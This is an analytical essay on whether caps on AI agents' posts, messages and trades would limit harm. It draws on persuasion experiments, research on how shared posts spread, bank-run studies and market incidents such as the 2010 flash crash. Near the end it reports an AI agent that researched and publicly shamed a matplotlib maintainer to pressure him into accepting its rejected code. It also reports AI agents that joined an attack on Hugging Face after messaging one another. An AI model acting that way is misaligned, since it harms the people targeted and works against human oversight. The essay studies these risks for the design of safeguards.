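Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes in opinion and, in one experiment, real donations. Their preprint covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with about six replies from the persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

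Compared with the control group, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points. The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants raised it by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3. The AI systems raised it by about 13. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

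Part of the second experiment amounted to a direct test of an action cap. In the first experiment, the AI systems had written 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In the second, the researchers held one set of AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as that of debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that beat them. The cap removed about 30 per cent of the AI's effect, although it shortened the replies by more than 80 per cent.

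The final experiment tested behaviour, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. Unlike the bank survey, this is evidence that a text conversation can get people to give money, although donating is a much smaller decision than moving one's savings.

The experiments measured effects only on the person in the conversation, not whether participants went on to persuade their friends, so we can't estimate *R* from them. More persuasive messages might spread further, but a long exchange tailored to one person may also be hard to pass on. If the persuasion doesn't spread, a cap on the number of messages limits the effect fairly well. Under X's limit of 200 replies a day, an agent could hold about 33 conversations of six replies each and might change some of those people's minds. This assumes they respond like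 the participants, who had agreed to talk and gave their ratings straight afterwards.

### Typical effects and rare ones

The measured gains are moderate. A single donation or rating led to between one and four further acts of the same kind, a downvote had no clear net effect, and a dozen signatures did little to increase support for a petition. These are averages, however, and an experiment can miss rare, large effects. If one donation in 1,000 led to a huge amount of further support, an experiment with 100 donations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case.

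Correction was common too, but it depended on people being able to judge for themselves. Listeners could play a song before they downloaded it, and readers could see whether a comment deserved its downvote. They also lost little by going against the majority. But depositors who hear that their bank is failing can't easily inspect its loans, and those who wait for the facts may be too late to get their money out.

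## Data on sharing, deposits and prices

Records from social networks, banks and stock exchanges can cover enough events to include the rare, large effects that an experiment may miss. But nobody assigned the posts, withdrawals or trades at random, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

### How often posts spread

Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced how seven kinds of product or content spread online, including news stories and videos on Twitter (now X), a Facebook app, a puzzle game and a paid phone service. Each person who shared or adopted something independently started a cascade, which also included everyone who then picked it up from them, directly or through others. Depending on the product, 73 to 96 per cent of cascades ended with the person who started them. The average cascade contained between 1.1 and 1.4 people, and fewer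 than 1 per cent contained more than seven.

Goel, Watts and Goldstein found that large cascades accounted for little of the online sharing or adoption of all seven products. Less than 10 per cent took place in cascades of more than ten people, and only 1 to 6 per cent more than one step from the person who went first. Large cascades could be rare and still account for most of the sharing, as happens with flu. Bird flu has probably jumped to humans hundreds of times and usually infected only a few people, but the 1918 pandemic infected more than 500 million.

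Their largest data sets covered about a million acts of sharing or purchase, too few to find many one-in-a-million events. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, therefore collected about a billion cascades. They took all the tweets from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to any of several popular news, video, picture or petition sites, and followed each link as people reposted it. On average, ten original posts led to three reposts. The table combines these figures with the example of an AI agent that X limits to 50 posts a day.

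| Size of cascade | Frequency | Average wait, one agent | Average wait, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 people | 1 in 4,000 | 80 days | 2 hours |
| At least 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 years | 2 days |
| A "viral hit" | about 1 in a million | 55 years | 20 days |

The waits assume that the agent's posts spread as well as the average link in the data. The wait would be much longer for an agent with no followers and might be short for one with a large audience. Most cascades of 100 people are harmless, so the waits are not estimates of how often an agent would do damage.

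### One big audience or many small ones

In the simple chain model, an average cascade of 1.3 people implies a reproduction number, *R*, of about 0.23. If every post had the same appeal and everyone had a similar audience, an *R* that low would produce a cascade of 100 people less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. The actual rate was 1 in 4,000, so the simple model can match the average but badly underestimates how often large cascades happen.

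Unequal audiences explain much of the difference. An ordinary user may have a few hundred followers and a celebrity tens of millions, so a celebrity's post can reach 1,000 reposts in a single step. Goel and colleagues measured how much each large cascade depended on such broadcasts. For a cascade of *n* people, they calculated the average number of steps between any two of them:

*ν* = (1 / *n*(*n* − 1)) × the sum of *d*ᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs,

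where *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps between persons *i* and *j*. If 99 people all repost directly from one account, almost every pair is two steps apart and *ν* is 1.98. If the post passes through many people who each bring in a few others, *ν* is much higher.

Pictures and videos spread mostly by broadcast. Even among cascades of 10,000 reposts or more, their median *ν* was below 3. Petitions depended more on chains, with a median between 7 and 8. For news, the median rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 people to nearly 8 in those of 3,000. Cascades of similar size ranged from almost pure broadcasts to one with a *ν* of 34, with no clean division into two types, and size was a very poor guide to how a post had spread. Goel and colleagues conclude that if anything consistently explains popularity, it is the size of the largest broadcast.

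They also tested several explanations by simulating cascades in a network of 25 million people, a billion times for each setting. When posts differed in appeal but people had audiences of similar size, the cascade sizes looked realistic, but large cascades always consisted of long chains, unlike the real ones. The simulations came closest to the Twitter data when audience sizes were very unequal and *r*, the average number of contacts multiplied by the chance that each one reposts, was about 0.5, but the simulated cascades were still less varied than the real ones.

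The value of 0.5 implies that keeping *R* below 1 may not make an agent safe. In a network with a few huge accounts, a post that is dying out on average can still reach one of them and spread widely. A cap on the number of posts is the same for an account with 200 followers as for one with two million. A cap on the agent's own audience would limit how many people see its posts directly, but a larger account could still repost them.

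Some posts that looked independent may not have been, since two people could have received the same link by email. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with long hashtags, which people are unlikely to pass on outside Twitter, and got similar results. The age of the data is a bigger concern, because in 2012 software chose much less of what people saw on social networks. However, *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, a 2026 paper on platforms such as X, Facebook and Weibo, describes research with the same general pattern, in which most cascades end early and a few grow explosively.

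Other users can also change how far a post spreads after it appears. On X, they can write a community note correcting a misleading post, which is shown if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares posts that received notes with how they would probably have fared without them, and finds sizable reductions in engagement. A post's gain can therefore depend on whether somebody corrects it in time.

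All of these rates describe people who decided whether to share something. Goel, Watts and Goldstein contrast such sharing with email viruses, which spread through many generations of computers because nobody has to decide to pass them on. AI agents that automatically act on one another's messages might resemble the viruses more than the people. If so, cascade sizes from Twitter would be a poor guide to how these agents behave.

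### True and false news

The best-known comparison of true and false news is a 2018 paper by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral about rumours on Twitter. They counted a story as true if one of six fact-checking organisations had verified it and false if one had rejected it, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. False rumours produced wider and deeper cascades than true ones, according to the summary in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022).

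A cascade that reaches more people will usually be wider and deeper whatever its content, so the different shapes of true and false news cascades may only reflect their different sizes. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later reanalysed the comparison and concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms, "differing primarily in the basic infectiousness of their spreading process", as quoted in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022).

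A modest increase in infectiousness can make large cascades much more likely. In the simple chain model, raising *R* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average cascade from 5 people to 10, but raises the chance of reaching 100 people from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 60. These values of *R* are illustrative and much higher than the Twitter average.

Fact-checkers have little reason to check a claim that nobody has noticed, so the sample leaves out most false posts that didn't spread. The sample can help us compare true and false rumours that became prominent enough to check, but not estimate how often a false post spreads. If true stories spread by the same mechanism, an agent that never posts anything false can still set off a large cascade.

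### Silicon Valley Bank

Moving a company's money out of a bank is a much more serious decision than reposting a message, which takes almost no effort. The best data on whether social media can influence the decision to withdraw come from March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups. The bank failed on 10 March. The chairman of a US congressional committee called the run "the first Twitter fueled bank run" (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026, *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*).

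That claim is hard to check by counting tweets during the run, because people tweet about a bank that is in trouble, so tweets and losses would coincide even if the tweets had no effect. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore ranks American banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the run, then compares what happened to their share prices. The sample contains about 5.4 million original tweets about banks from January 2020 to March 2023.

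In the paper's August 2025 revision, banks with high earlier exposure to Twitter lost an extra 4.3 percentage points of their stock market value during the run. The widely quoted figure of 6.6 points comes from a June 2023 draft, which compared the most exposed third of banks with the rest. The later estimate is about a third smaller, but still substantial for a difference in exposure that existed before the run began.

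Share prices stand in for withdrawals here because hourly deposit data were not readily available. But a shareholder can lose money because other shareholders panic, even if every depositor stays. Cookson and colleagues do, however, also find that Twitter exposure, combined with the usual risk factors for runs, predicts greater deposit outflows over the first quarter of 2023.

Many American banks held investments that had lost value as interest rates rose, and many had deposits too large for insurance to cover fully. In the 2023 draft, the banks in most danger had both large losses and many uninsured deposits. Losses alone did not explain which banks' shares fell most. Twitter exposure made the position of the most endangered banks worse. Among these banks, those with the most Twitter activity lost about 30 per cent of their market value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little activity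 lost about 15 per cent. This fits Morris and Shin's model, in which bad news matters most for a bank near its threshold.

The draft also compares a bank's share price in the five minutes before and after individual tweets. During the run, even tweets with a neutral tone were associated with a significant fall in the price, whereas the effect before the run was small and statistically insignificant. Even an agent limited to one post a day could probably have had a large effect during the run.

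The two versions differ on negative tweets. The draft reported that they were followed by immediate losses, and that the effect was about ten times stronger when the tweets came from the start-up community. According to the revised abstract, the attention a bank received amplified the risks of a run, especially when many people retweeted the posts about it, but negative sentiment did not. That result is consistent with Morris and Shin's publicity multiplier. If the result is right, a filter that stops an agent from posting alarming claims about banks would leave part of the risk, because calm posts also add to the attention.

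Three other explanations are difficult to separate from the effect of Twitter:

- Founders and investors in start-ups knew one another and could send private messages, which the data do not include. Banks that these people tweeted about were probably also the banks they discussed in private.
- Customers who use social media a lot may be more likely to bank online, and so able to move their money within minutes.
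- Some banks may have been in worse condition than their reported losses and uninsured deposits suggest, and people who knew this may have both tweeted more and sold their shares.

Cookson and colleagues reduce the last problem by controlling for the measurable risks. They also show that the number of tweets in the previous four hours predicts losses in the next hour, even after allowing for recent share price movements. This rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which people tweet about a fall that has already happened. A private message could still have caused people to tweet first and sell afterwards.

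The results also concern differences between banks, so they don't show whether Silicon Valley Bank would have survived without Twitter. Investors discussed the bank there first, under its stock market symbol, and a wave of more general tweets followed later in the day. Between 8 and 13 March, people posted 6,528 tweets about the bank that contained words associated with a run, such as "withdraw". Removing any one of them wouldn't have changed the bank's losses or the fact that its depositors were unusually well connected. By then, a cap on one account's posts would probably have made little difference, unless that account's post was one of the few that everyone saw.

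### Deposits in quieter times

To test whether Twitter matters outside a crisis like that of March 2023, Gam and colleagues studied American banks from 2009 to 2022. Each quarter, they sorted the banks into thirds by the number of tweets about their parent companies, and measured how deposits changed when profits fell. They focused on non-core deposits, which include large fixed-term deposits above the insurance limit and are more likely to be withdrawn than money in ordinary accounts.

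Non-core deposits were 74 per cent more sensitive to profits at the most-tweeted banks than at the least-tweeted ones, but the amounts of money involved are small. The coefficients from the main comparison imply that if return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) fell by 10 percentage points, a bank in the most-tweeted third would lose extra non-core deposits worth about 1 per cent of its assets over two quarters, compared with a bank in the least-tweeted third. Comparing banks only within the same quarter reduces the extra loss to about 0.6 per cent, and the difference between the middle and bottom thirds is no longer statistically significant.

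Attention had no such effect when profits were above normal, and none on core deposits, many of which are insured. The effect was larger at banks that relied heavily on non-core deposits or held few assets they could sell quickly. So even outside a crisis, the effect of a given amount of attention depended on the state of the bank. The effect was also stronger when there were more likes and retweets per tweet, as in the data on Silicon Valley Bank.

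In November 2017, Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters for reasons unrelated to banks, which allows a test of whether the tweets were the cause. Over the next six quarters, tweets about banks that had previously received little attention rose by nearly 38 per cent relative to tweets about other banks. The sensitivity of these banks' non-core deposits to profits more than doubled, from 0.115 to 0.272.

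That is suspiciously large. The relationship between tweets and deposits elsewhere in the same paper implies that 38 per cent more tweets should raise sensitivity by only about 9 per cent. Something else may have changed for the less-discussed banks at around the same time, or the estimate may be imprecise. The test supports the idea that attention has some effect, but I would not use it to calculate the size of that effect.

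Data from a Greek bank give a more direct estimate of how much depositors react to one another. Gam and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Artavanis, Paravisini and colleagues, which attributes about two-thirds of the withdrawals from a large Greek bank to its worsening condition and the rest to changes in what depositors expected others to do. Total withdrawals were therefore about €1.50 for each euro that would have left anyway. This is a gain of 1.5, close to the 1.66 in Morris and Shin's example of lenders. One bank isn't enough to establish a general rule, and expectations may have mattered far more on some days than they did on average.

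### How much a purchase moves the market

The equivalent measure for trades is the price multiplier, which Gabaix and Koijen estimate at about five for the American stock market. The multiplier is hard to estimate because good news can make investors move money into shares and also raise prices directly. If shares rise by 5 per cent in a month when investors add money worth 1 per cent of the market, the money may have caused all, part or none of the rise.

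The solution is to find purchases unrelated to the news. Gabaix and Koijen look at the flows of large groups of investors and remove what the groups have in common, since shared movements probably reflect shared news. Suppose pension funds own 30 per cent of the market and increase their holdings by 3 per cent, while most other groups increase theirs by 1 per cent. The unexplained part is 2 per cent of the pension funds' holdings, or 0.6 per cent of the whole market. If prices rise by an extra 3 per cent on such occasions, the multiplier is 3 / 0.6 = 5.

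The estimate is weakest in assuming that the unexplained purchases are unrelated to news. Pension funds might have bought more because they noticed something other investors had missed, in which case the price would have risen anyway and the estimated multiplier would be too high. The estimate also depends on how well the researchers identified what the groups have in common, and only a few groups are large enough to move the whole market. An effect that lasts for a quarter may fade over several years as other investors sell.

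Even if five is correct, it is an average for large movements of money into the entire market. It doesn't measure the effect of an agent buying a thinly traded share late at night, which could be much greater. It also doesn't apply to an agent that moves prices with a post, because everyone can revise their view of what shares are worth without any money flowing into or out of them.

### How much trading is a reaction to other trading

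If trades follow a Hawkes process with a constant background rate, researchers can estimate *R* from how much the number of trades varies from hour to hour. Over periods much longer than the reactions last,

variance / mean = 1 / (1 − *R*)², and so *R* = 1 − √(mean / variance).

Suppose a market averages 600 trades an hour, with a variance of 15,000. The variance is 25 times the average, which gives an *R* of 0.8.

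But a market where traders don't react to each other can produce the same numbers. Suppose that outside news makes half the hours busy, averaging 720 trades, and the other half quiet, averaging 480. Within each hour the trades are independent. The overall average is again 600. Chance contributes 600 to the variance and the difference between busy and quiet hours contributes 120² = 14,400, for a total of 15,000. The formula still gives an *R* of 0.8, although the true value is 0.

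This problem is central to a dispute about whether financial markets operate close to *R* = 1, the critical value at which one trade could set off an unlimited number of others. Estimates tend to be close to 1 when the model allows a trade to influence others for hours or days. Critics reply that slow changes in the background rate look exactly like this lasting influence. Researchers can allow for regular patterns, such as heavy trading when the market opens, but news arrives irregularly, and trading records don't include the reason for each trade.

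A high *R* would not necessarily make prices unstable, since a purchase can prompt sales as well as purchases. It would still affect how many trades a cap prevents. If *R* really is 0.8, a cap that stops an agent from placing ten trades an hour removes about 50 trades an hour from the market, because each of the ten would have led to four more on average. If the bursts come from outside news, the same cap removes only the agent's ten.

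## Cases in which one post, order or message was followed by a large reaction

It is often hard to tell how much of a reaction a post caused, even in the most famous cases, where prices moved so soon afterwards that the reason for the trading seems obvious. Journalists and regulators have reconstructed several such cases, some minute by minute.

### The false tariff headline, 7 April 2025

American share prices had been falling since 2 April, when President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said the president would decide. Less than two hours later, his answer had turned into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

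- **10:09** Share prices start to rise.
- **10:11** Hammer Capital, a small anonymous account on X, posts the headline.
- **10:12** T3 Live, another account that follows the markets, posts it.
- **10:13** Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posts it.
- **10:15** A presenter on the business channel CNBC reads it out.
- **10:18** CNBC shows it in a banner on screen, because an employee wrongly believes that someone has confirmed it.
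- **10:20** The news agency Reuters reports it, citing CNBC.
- **10:33** CNBC reports that the White House calls it "fake news".

These times come from Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025), a PolitiFact fact-check, and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had opened 4.7 per cent down and was up 3.4 per cent at its peak. It gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, and closed 0.2 per cent down.

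The price rise began two minutes before the earliest post that PolitiFact could find. Hammer Capital later said it had only repeated a headline that trading desks were sending out at 10:09. The owner of Walter Bloomberg also claimed to have seen the headline at 10:09, and nobody has established where it came from. So Hammer Capital, the small account that became famous for moving the market, may have repeated a rumour that was already raising prices. NPR counted just over 1,100 followers for the account, while PolitiFact counted nearly 700. If a cap had stopped Hammer Capital from posting, T3 Live might still have posted the headline a minute later.

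The rising price also helped to spread the rumour. Walter Bloomberg's owner found nothing on the main newswires but saw that the market had jumped by about 4.5 per cent, and concluded that the headline was reliable. CNBC's presenters repeated the headline while trying to explain the same rally, and Reuters then relied on CNBC. The audience grew at each step although nobody had any new evidence, much as in an information cascade. A market news site, ForexLive, warned at 10:14 that the source was unclear, but CNBC and Reuters ran the headline anyway.

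Traders were roughly right about what a pause would be worth. The false headline lifted the S&P 500 by about eight percentage points from its opening level. Trump announced a real pause two days later, and the average share rose by about 8.3 per cent that day, according to *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026). The comparison is rough, because the real order kept a 10 per cent tariff on most countries and raised the rate on China to 125 per cent. Still, it suggests that the false headline caused such a large gain because traders thought they had learned what one man was about to decide, and the decision was worth trillions of dollars. A false headline from the same account about a settled policy would probably have had no effect on the market.

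The swing may also have had a lasting effect. NDTV's *This Is Madness* (2025) reports that the selling eased afterwards, as some investors realised how quickly prices could rise without them. But other news also affected prices that day. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* mentions that Trump signalled he was open to trade talks and that the head of the investment firm BlackRock passed on warnings of a recession.

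### The hacked Associated Press tweet, 23 April 2013

An earlier case has a much clearer trigger. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers falsely announced from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a large news agency, that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. People retweeted the message about 4,000 times before Twitter suspended the account 15 minutes later, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

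The S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion of its value in what Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* calls a "three-minute plunge", and the Dow Jones index fell by 0.98 per cent. Prices then recovered about as fast as they had fallen, so the recovery was probably well under way when the AP issued its denial at 1:12. All the major indexes ended the day higher. (Newsday has the S&P 500 falling and recovering in about five seconds, which doesn't fit the other accounts.)

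We can be fairly sure that the tweet started the fall, because the rumour came from the AP's account and prices began to drop almost at once. Other prices moved as they would after a real attack. The oil price fell and investors bought government bonds (The Washington Times, 2013), and both moves soon reversed. By contrast, nobody knows who started the tariff rumour.

*Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) argues that one tweet alone cannot explain the loss, and points to automated trading and the spread of the news from person to person. This argument concerns the size of the reaction and is compatible with the tweet being the trigger. The paper adds that investors trusted the AP enough to act without checking. They also had reason to fear an attack, since bombs had killed three people at the Boston Marathon eight days earlier.

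The account had nearly two million followers, but its reputation probably mattered more than the size of its audience. A limit on the number of posts would not have prevented the false report, but requiring two people to approve each post might have. Which account an AI agent uses may therefore matter far more than how many posts it can make.

Gandel (2013) recounts that less than a year before this crash, the futurist Jamais Cascio predicted that hackers would place a false story with a major news outlet, automated accounts would repeat it, and the market would crash. Cascio was right about the method, although he didn't say when it would happen.

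### The Citrini essay, February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published an essay that imagined AI agents replacing office workers, who then spend less, which leads companies to cut costs by replacing more workers. In the story, the S&P 500 has fallen by 38 per cent by June 2028. The AP could deny its tweet in two sentences, but nobody could do that with this essay, because it was openly fiction and contained no news.

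Besides the essay, tariff news was another possible explanation for Monday's fall. On the Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's main tariffs and he had announced a 10 per cent tariff to replace them, which he raised to 15 per cent on the Saturday. Early on Monday, S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that track the index, were down by only 0.22 per cent, and Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization*, attributed this to tariffs. The index opened almost flat and rose briefly, but ended the day down 1 per cent.

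Neither explanation fits this timing well, because investors had known about the new tariff since Saturday and the essay had circulated widely over the weekend, before prices began to fall after the opening. Perhaps more traders read the essay that morning, or noticed that others were worried about it. Anthropic also made its announcement about COBOL that Monday, and IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market*.

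Journalists disagreed about the cause. City AM blamed the essay for a sharp sell-off in technology shares. ABC News' *Dow closes down more than 800 points after Trump ratchets up tariffs* (2026) put the tariffs first. The AP's market report, Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), discussed tariffs and fears about AI at length without mentioning Citrini.

Some commentators may have copied their explanation from one another. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a note for a large broker's customers, Sosnick (2026) wrote at midday that the essay was "said to be" the immediate cause, but that he had not been able to read it and was relying on news articles. The Financial Times, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that blog posts now move shares, or at least that "people think that they do".

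The best evidence that the essay affected the market is that shares in payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard fell on Monday. The essay had described AI agents taking business from them, and a tariff on imported goods does them no obvious harm. Many other falls had separate explanations. The security company CrowdStrike lost 9.8 per cent after Anthropic released a tool that finds flaws in code, airlines fell because a snowstorm had cancelled thousands of flights, and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk fell 16.4 per cent after a disappointing trial. Even the fall in payment companies is not conclusive evidence, because they might have been next without any essay. In the previous weeks, fear of AI had already driven down shares in software companies, insurance brokers, wealth managers, property brokers and logistics companies in turn.

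On Tuesday, the S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of its loss, as Choe (2026) reported in *The AI love-hate trade roars*, and by Wednesday's close it was above the previous Friday's level. The Dow was still about 0.3 per cent below its Friday level, according to the figures in Choe's *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon* (2026).

Economists criticized the essay's reasoning. Tyler Cowen argued that if AI produces far more goods, somebody must receive the income from selling them, and prices must fall until people can buy them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *People are getting fake news on their phones*). The trading firm Citadel Securities argued that the spiral would limit itself, because rapid automation would raise the demand for computing power, and so its price, until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. It also pointed out that job postings for software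 engineers were up 11 per cent on the year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman agreed that the forecast was wrong but allowed for one exception. If the people and companies that lose from AI were heavily in debt, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, though he saw no evidence for this.

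The rebuttals have little bearing on whether the essay moved prices, because investors can react to a bad argument or to the expectation that others will. Not all of them can explain the recovery either, since Lichtenberg's article on the Citadel report appeared on Thursday, when the S&P 500 had already made up its loss.

### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a trade on which the trader had set a cap. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the two US regulators involved, published their joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

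Traders had been uneasy all day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

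A limit like this can help keep a program from overwhelming buyers, because a market can usually absorb larger sales when more people are trading. But the volume includes trades that other people make in response to the program. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades absorbed almost none of the selling, but under the 9 per cent rule they alone allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

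A simple model shows how far such a cap can loosen. Suppose that other people would trade 10,000 contracts a minute anyway, and that they trade *k* more for each contract the program sells. The program's sales in the next minute are then

*s*(*t* + 1) = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + *k*) × *s*(*t*)].

If nobody reacts, *k* is 0 and the sale takes about 76 minutes. It takes about 40 minutes if *k* is 5, and about 16 if *k* is 9. If *k* is above about 10, the permitted rate keeps rising until the program has sold everything. A fixed cap of 1,000 contracts a minute would have made the sale last at least 75 minutes, whatever anyone else did.

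The real sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had needed more than five hours to sell a similar number of contracts using methods that also took account of price and time. The joint report warns that in a volatile market, high volume is not a reliable sign that there are enough willing buyers.

Share indices fell by a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m., but before then some had traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

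CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed the emphasis on this one order. In a statement that October, it said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the seller completed more than half of the order while prices were rising. The first point is weaker, because the day's volume includes trades that the crash produced. The regulators' figures are consistent with the second, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall. In the same minutes, the mutual fund company and other investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts in total, so the program accounted for less than half of that selling.

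Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used trading records to show that high-frequency firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the preceding days. The reaction therefore didn't depend on anyone panicking or changing strategy, because ordinary habits were enough once the selling became unusually heavy. US authorities later said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash. In 2015 they charged him with misleading the market, on that day and many others, by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

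So we can't say that the order alone caused the crash. But if the order followed normal practice and stayed within its 9 per cent limit, as CME said in defending it, then keeping to the limit was not enough to rule out a crash.

### When the act was an AI agent's

The best-documented attack by an AI agent on a private person took place in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, had rejected code from an agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that the agent then researched his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. He took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

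The project didn't accept the agent's code, and the agent later apologised, but the dispute drew far more attention than a rejected piece of code normally would. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica had to withdraw its article on the dispute because it included quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Much of the audience probably learned of the attack from Shambaugh's own response, so the reaction was large partly because he defended himself. The damage is also harder to reverse than a fall in a share price, which can recover in minutes, because he can't make strangers forget what they have read about him.

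In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, ran an X account called Truth Terminal whose posts came from a language model. That October somebody else created a cryptocurrency token, Goatseus Maximus, based on one of the account's running jokes, and the account promoted it. By mid-November the token had a nominal value (the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens) of more than $1 billion, although the holders could never all have sold at that price. It later lost over 90 per cent of that value. This is weak evidence for the power of a single post, because the account posted about the token repeatedly and cryptocurrencies were booming at the time.

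AI agents can also prompt one another to act. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face after exchanging messages during a security test.

| Case | Act | Reaction | Duration | Did it reverse? | What else was under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Order to sell 75,000 futures contracts | Share indices fell a further 5–6% | About half an hour | Mostly | Greek debt crisis, other heavy selling |
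| AP tweet, April 2013 | One false tweet | S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion | A few minutes | Yes | Recent Boston bombing |
| Truth Terminal, October 2024 | Repeated posts about a token | Nominal value above $1 billion | About five weeks to the peak | Yes, over the following months | Boom in cryptocurrencies |
| Tariff headline, April 2025 | False headline of unknown origin | S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion, then lost $2.5 trillion | About half an hour | Yes, though selling eased | Days of losses over tariffs |
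| Matplotlib, February 2026 | One blog post | Wide public argument about one volunteer | Days | Only partly | Debate about code written by AI |
| Citrini essay, February 2026 | One essay | S&P 500 fell 1%, Dow 1.7% | One day | S&P 500 recovered in two days | New tariffs, new AI tools, a snowstorm |

### What the cases leave open

We know about these cases only because the reactions were large, so we can't use them to estimate how common such reactions are. Goatseus Maximus was created on a website where users were launching thousands of tokens a day, and almost all of those tokens soon became worthless.

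Selection can even produce a convincing case where the act had no effect at all. Suppose that ten gloomy essays about the economy go viral in a year, each on a Sunday, and that shares fall by 1 per cent or more on one Monday in ten regardless. The chance that at least one of the essays comes just before such a fall is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Newspapers would then very likely connect the two. Coincidence could explain the Citrini case, although the fall in payment shares is a reason to doubt it. It can't plausibly explain the AP tweet, because a sudden drop and recovery within a few minutes is much rarer than a fall in the market on a Monday.

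The cases also make the gain look larger than it usually is, because reporters choose the start and end of a swing after seeing the prices and so measure from the lowest point to the highest. Most of these reactions came when people were already nervous or excited, which fits the theory that the underlying condition matters, but the list leaves out the nervous days on which a false rumour had no effect. To find out how much nervousness adds to a reaction, we would have to compare similar posts on calm and nervous days.

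Even with perfect records, there may be no correct answer to how much of a fall one act caused. Suppose share prices fell only because the essay and the tariff news came together. Removing either one would have prevented the fall, so by that test each is responsible for 100 per cent of it. If either alone would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, and the same test makes each responsible for none of it.

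A person who sets a cap needs to know what would have happened without the act. Preventing the AP tweet would almost certainly have prevented the whole reaction. Preventing any single tweet in the run on Silicon Valley Bank would probably have left the run almost unchanged. The tariff headline is in between, because the rally would not have happened without the headline but might well have happened without Hammer Capital's post.

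## Simulated populations of AI agents

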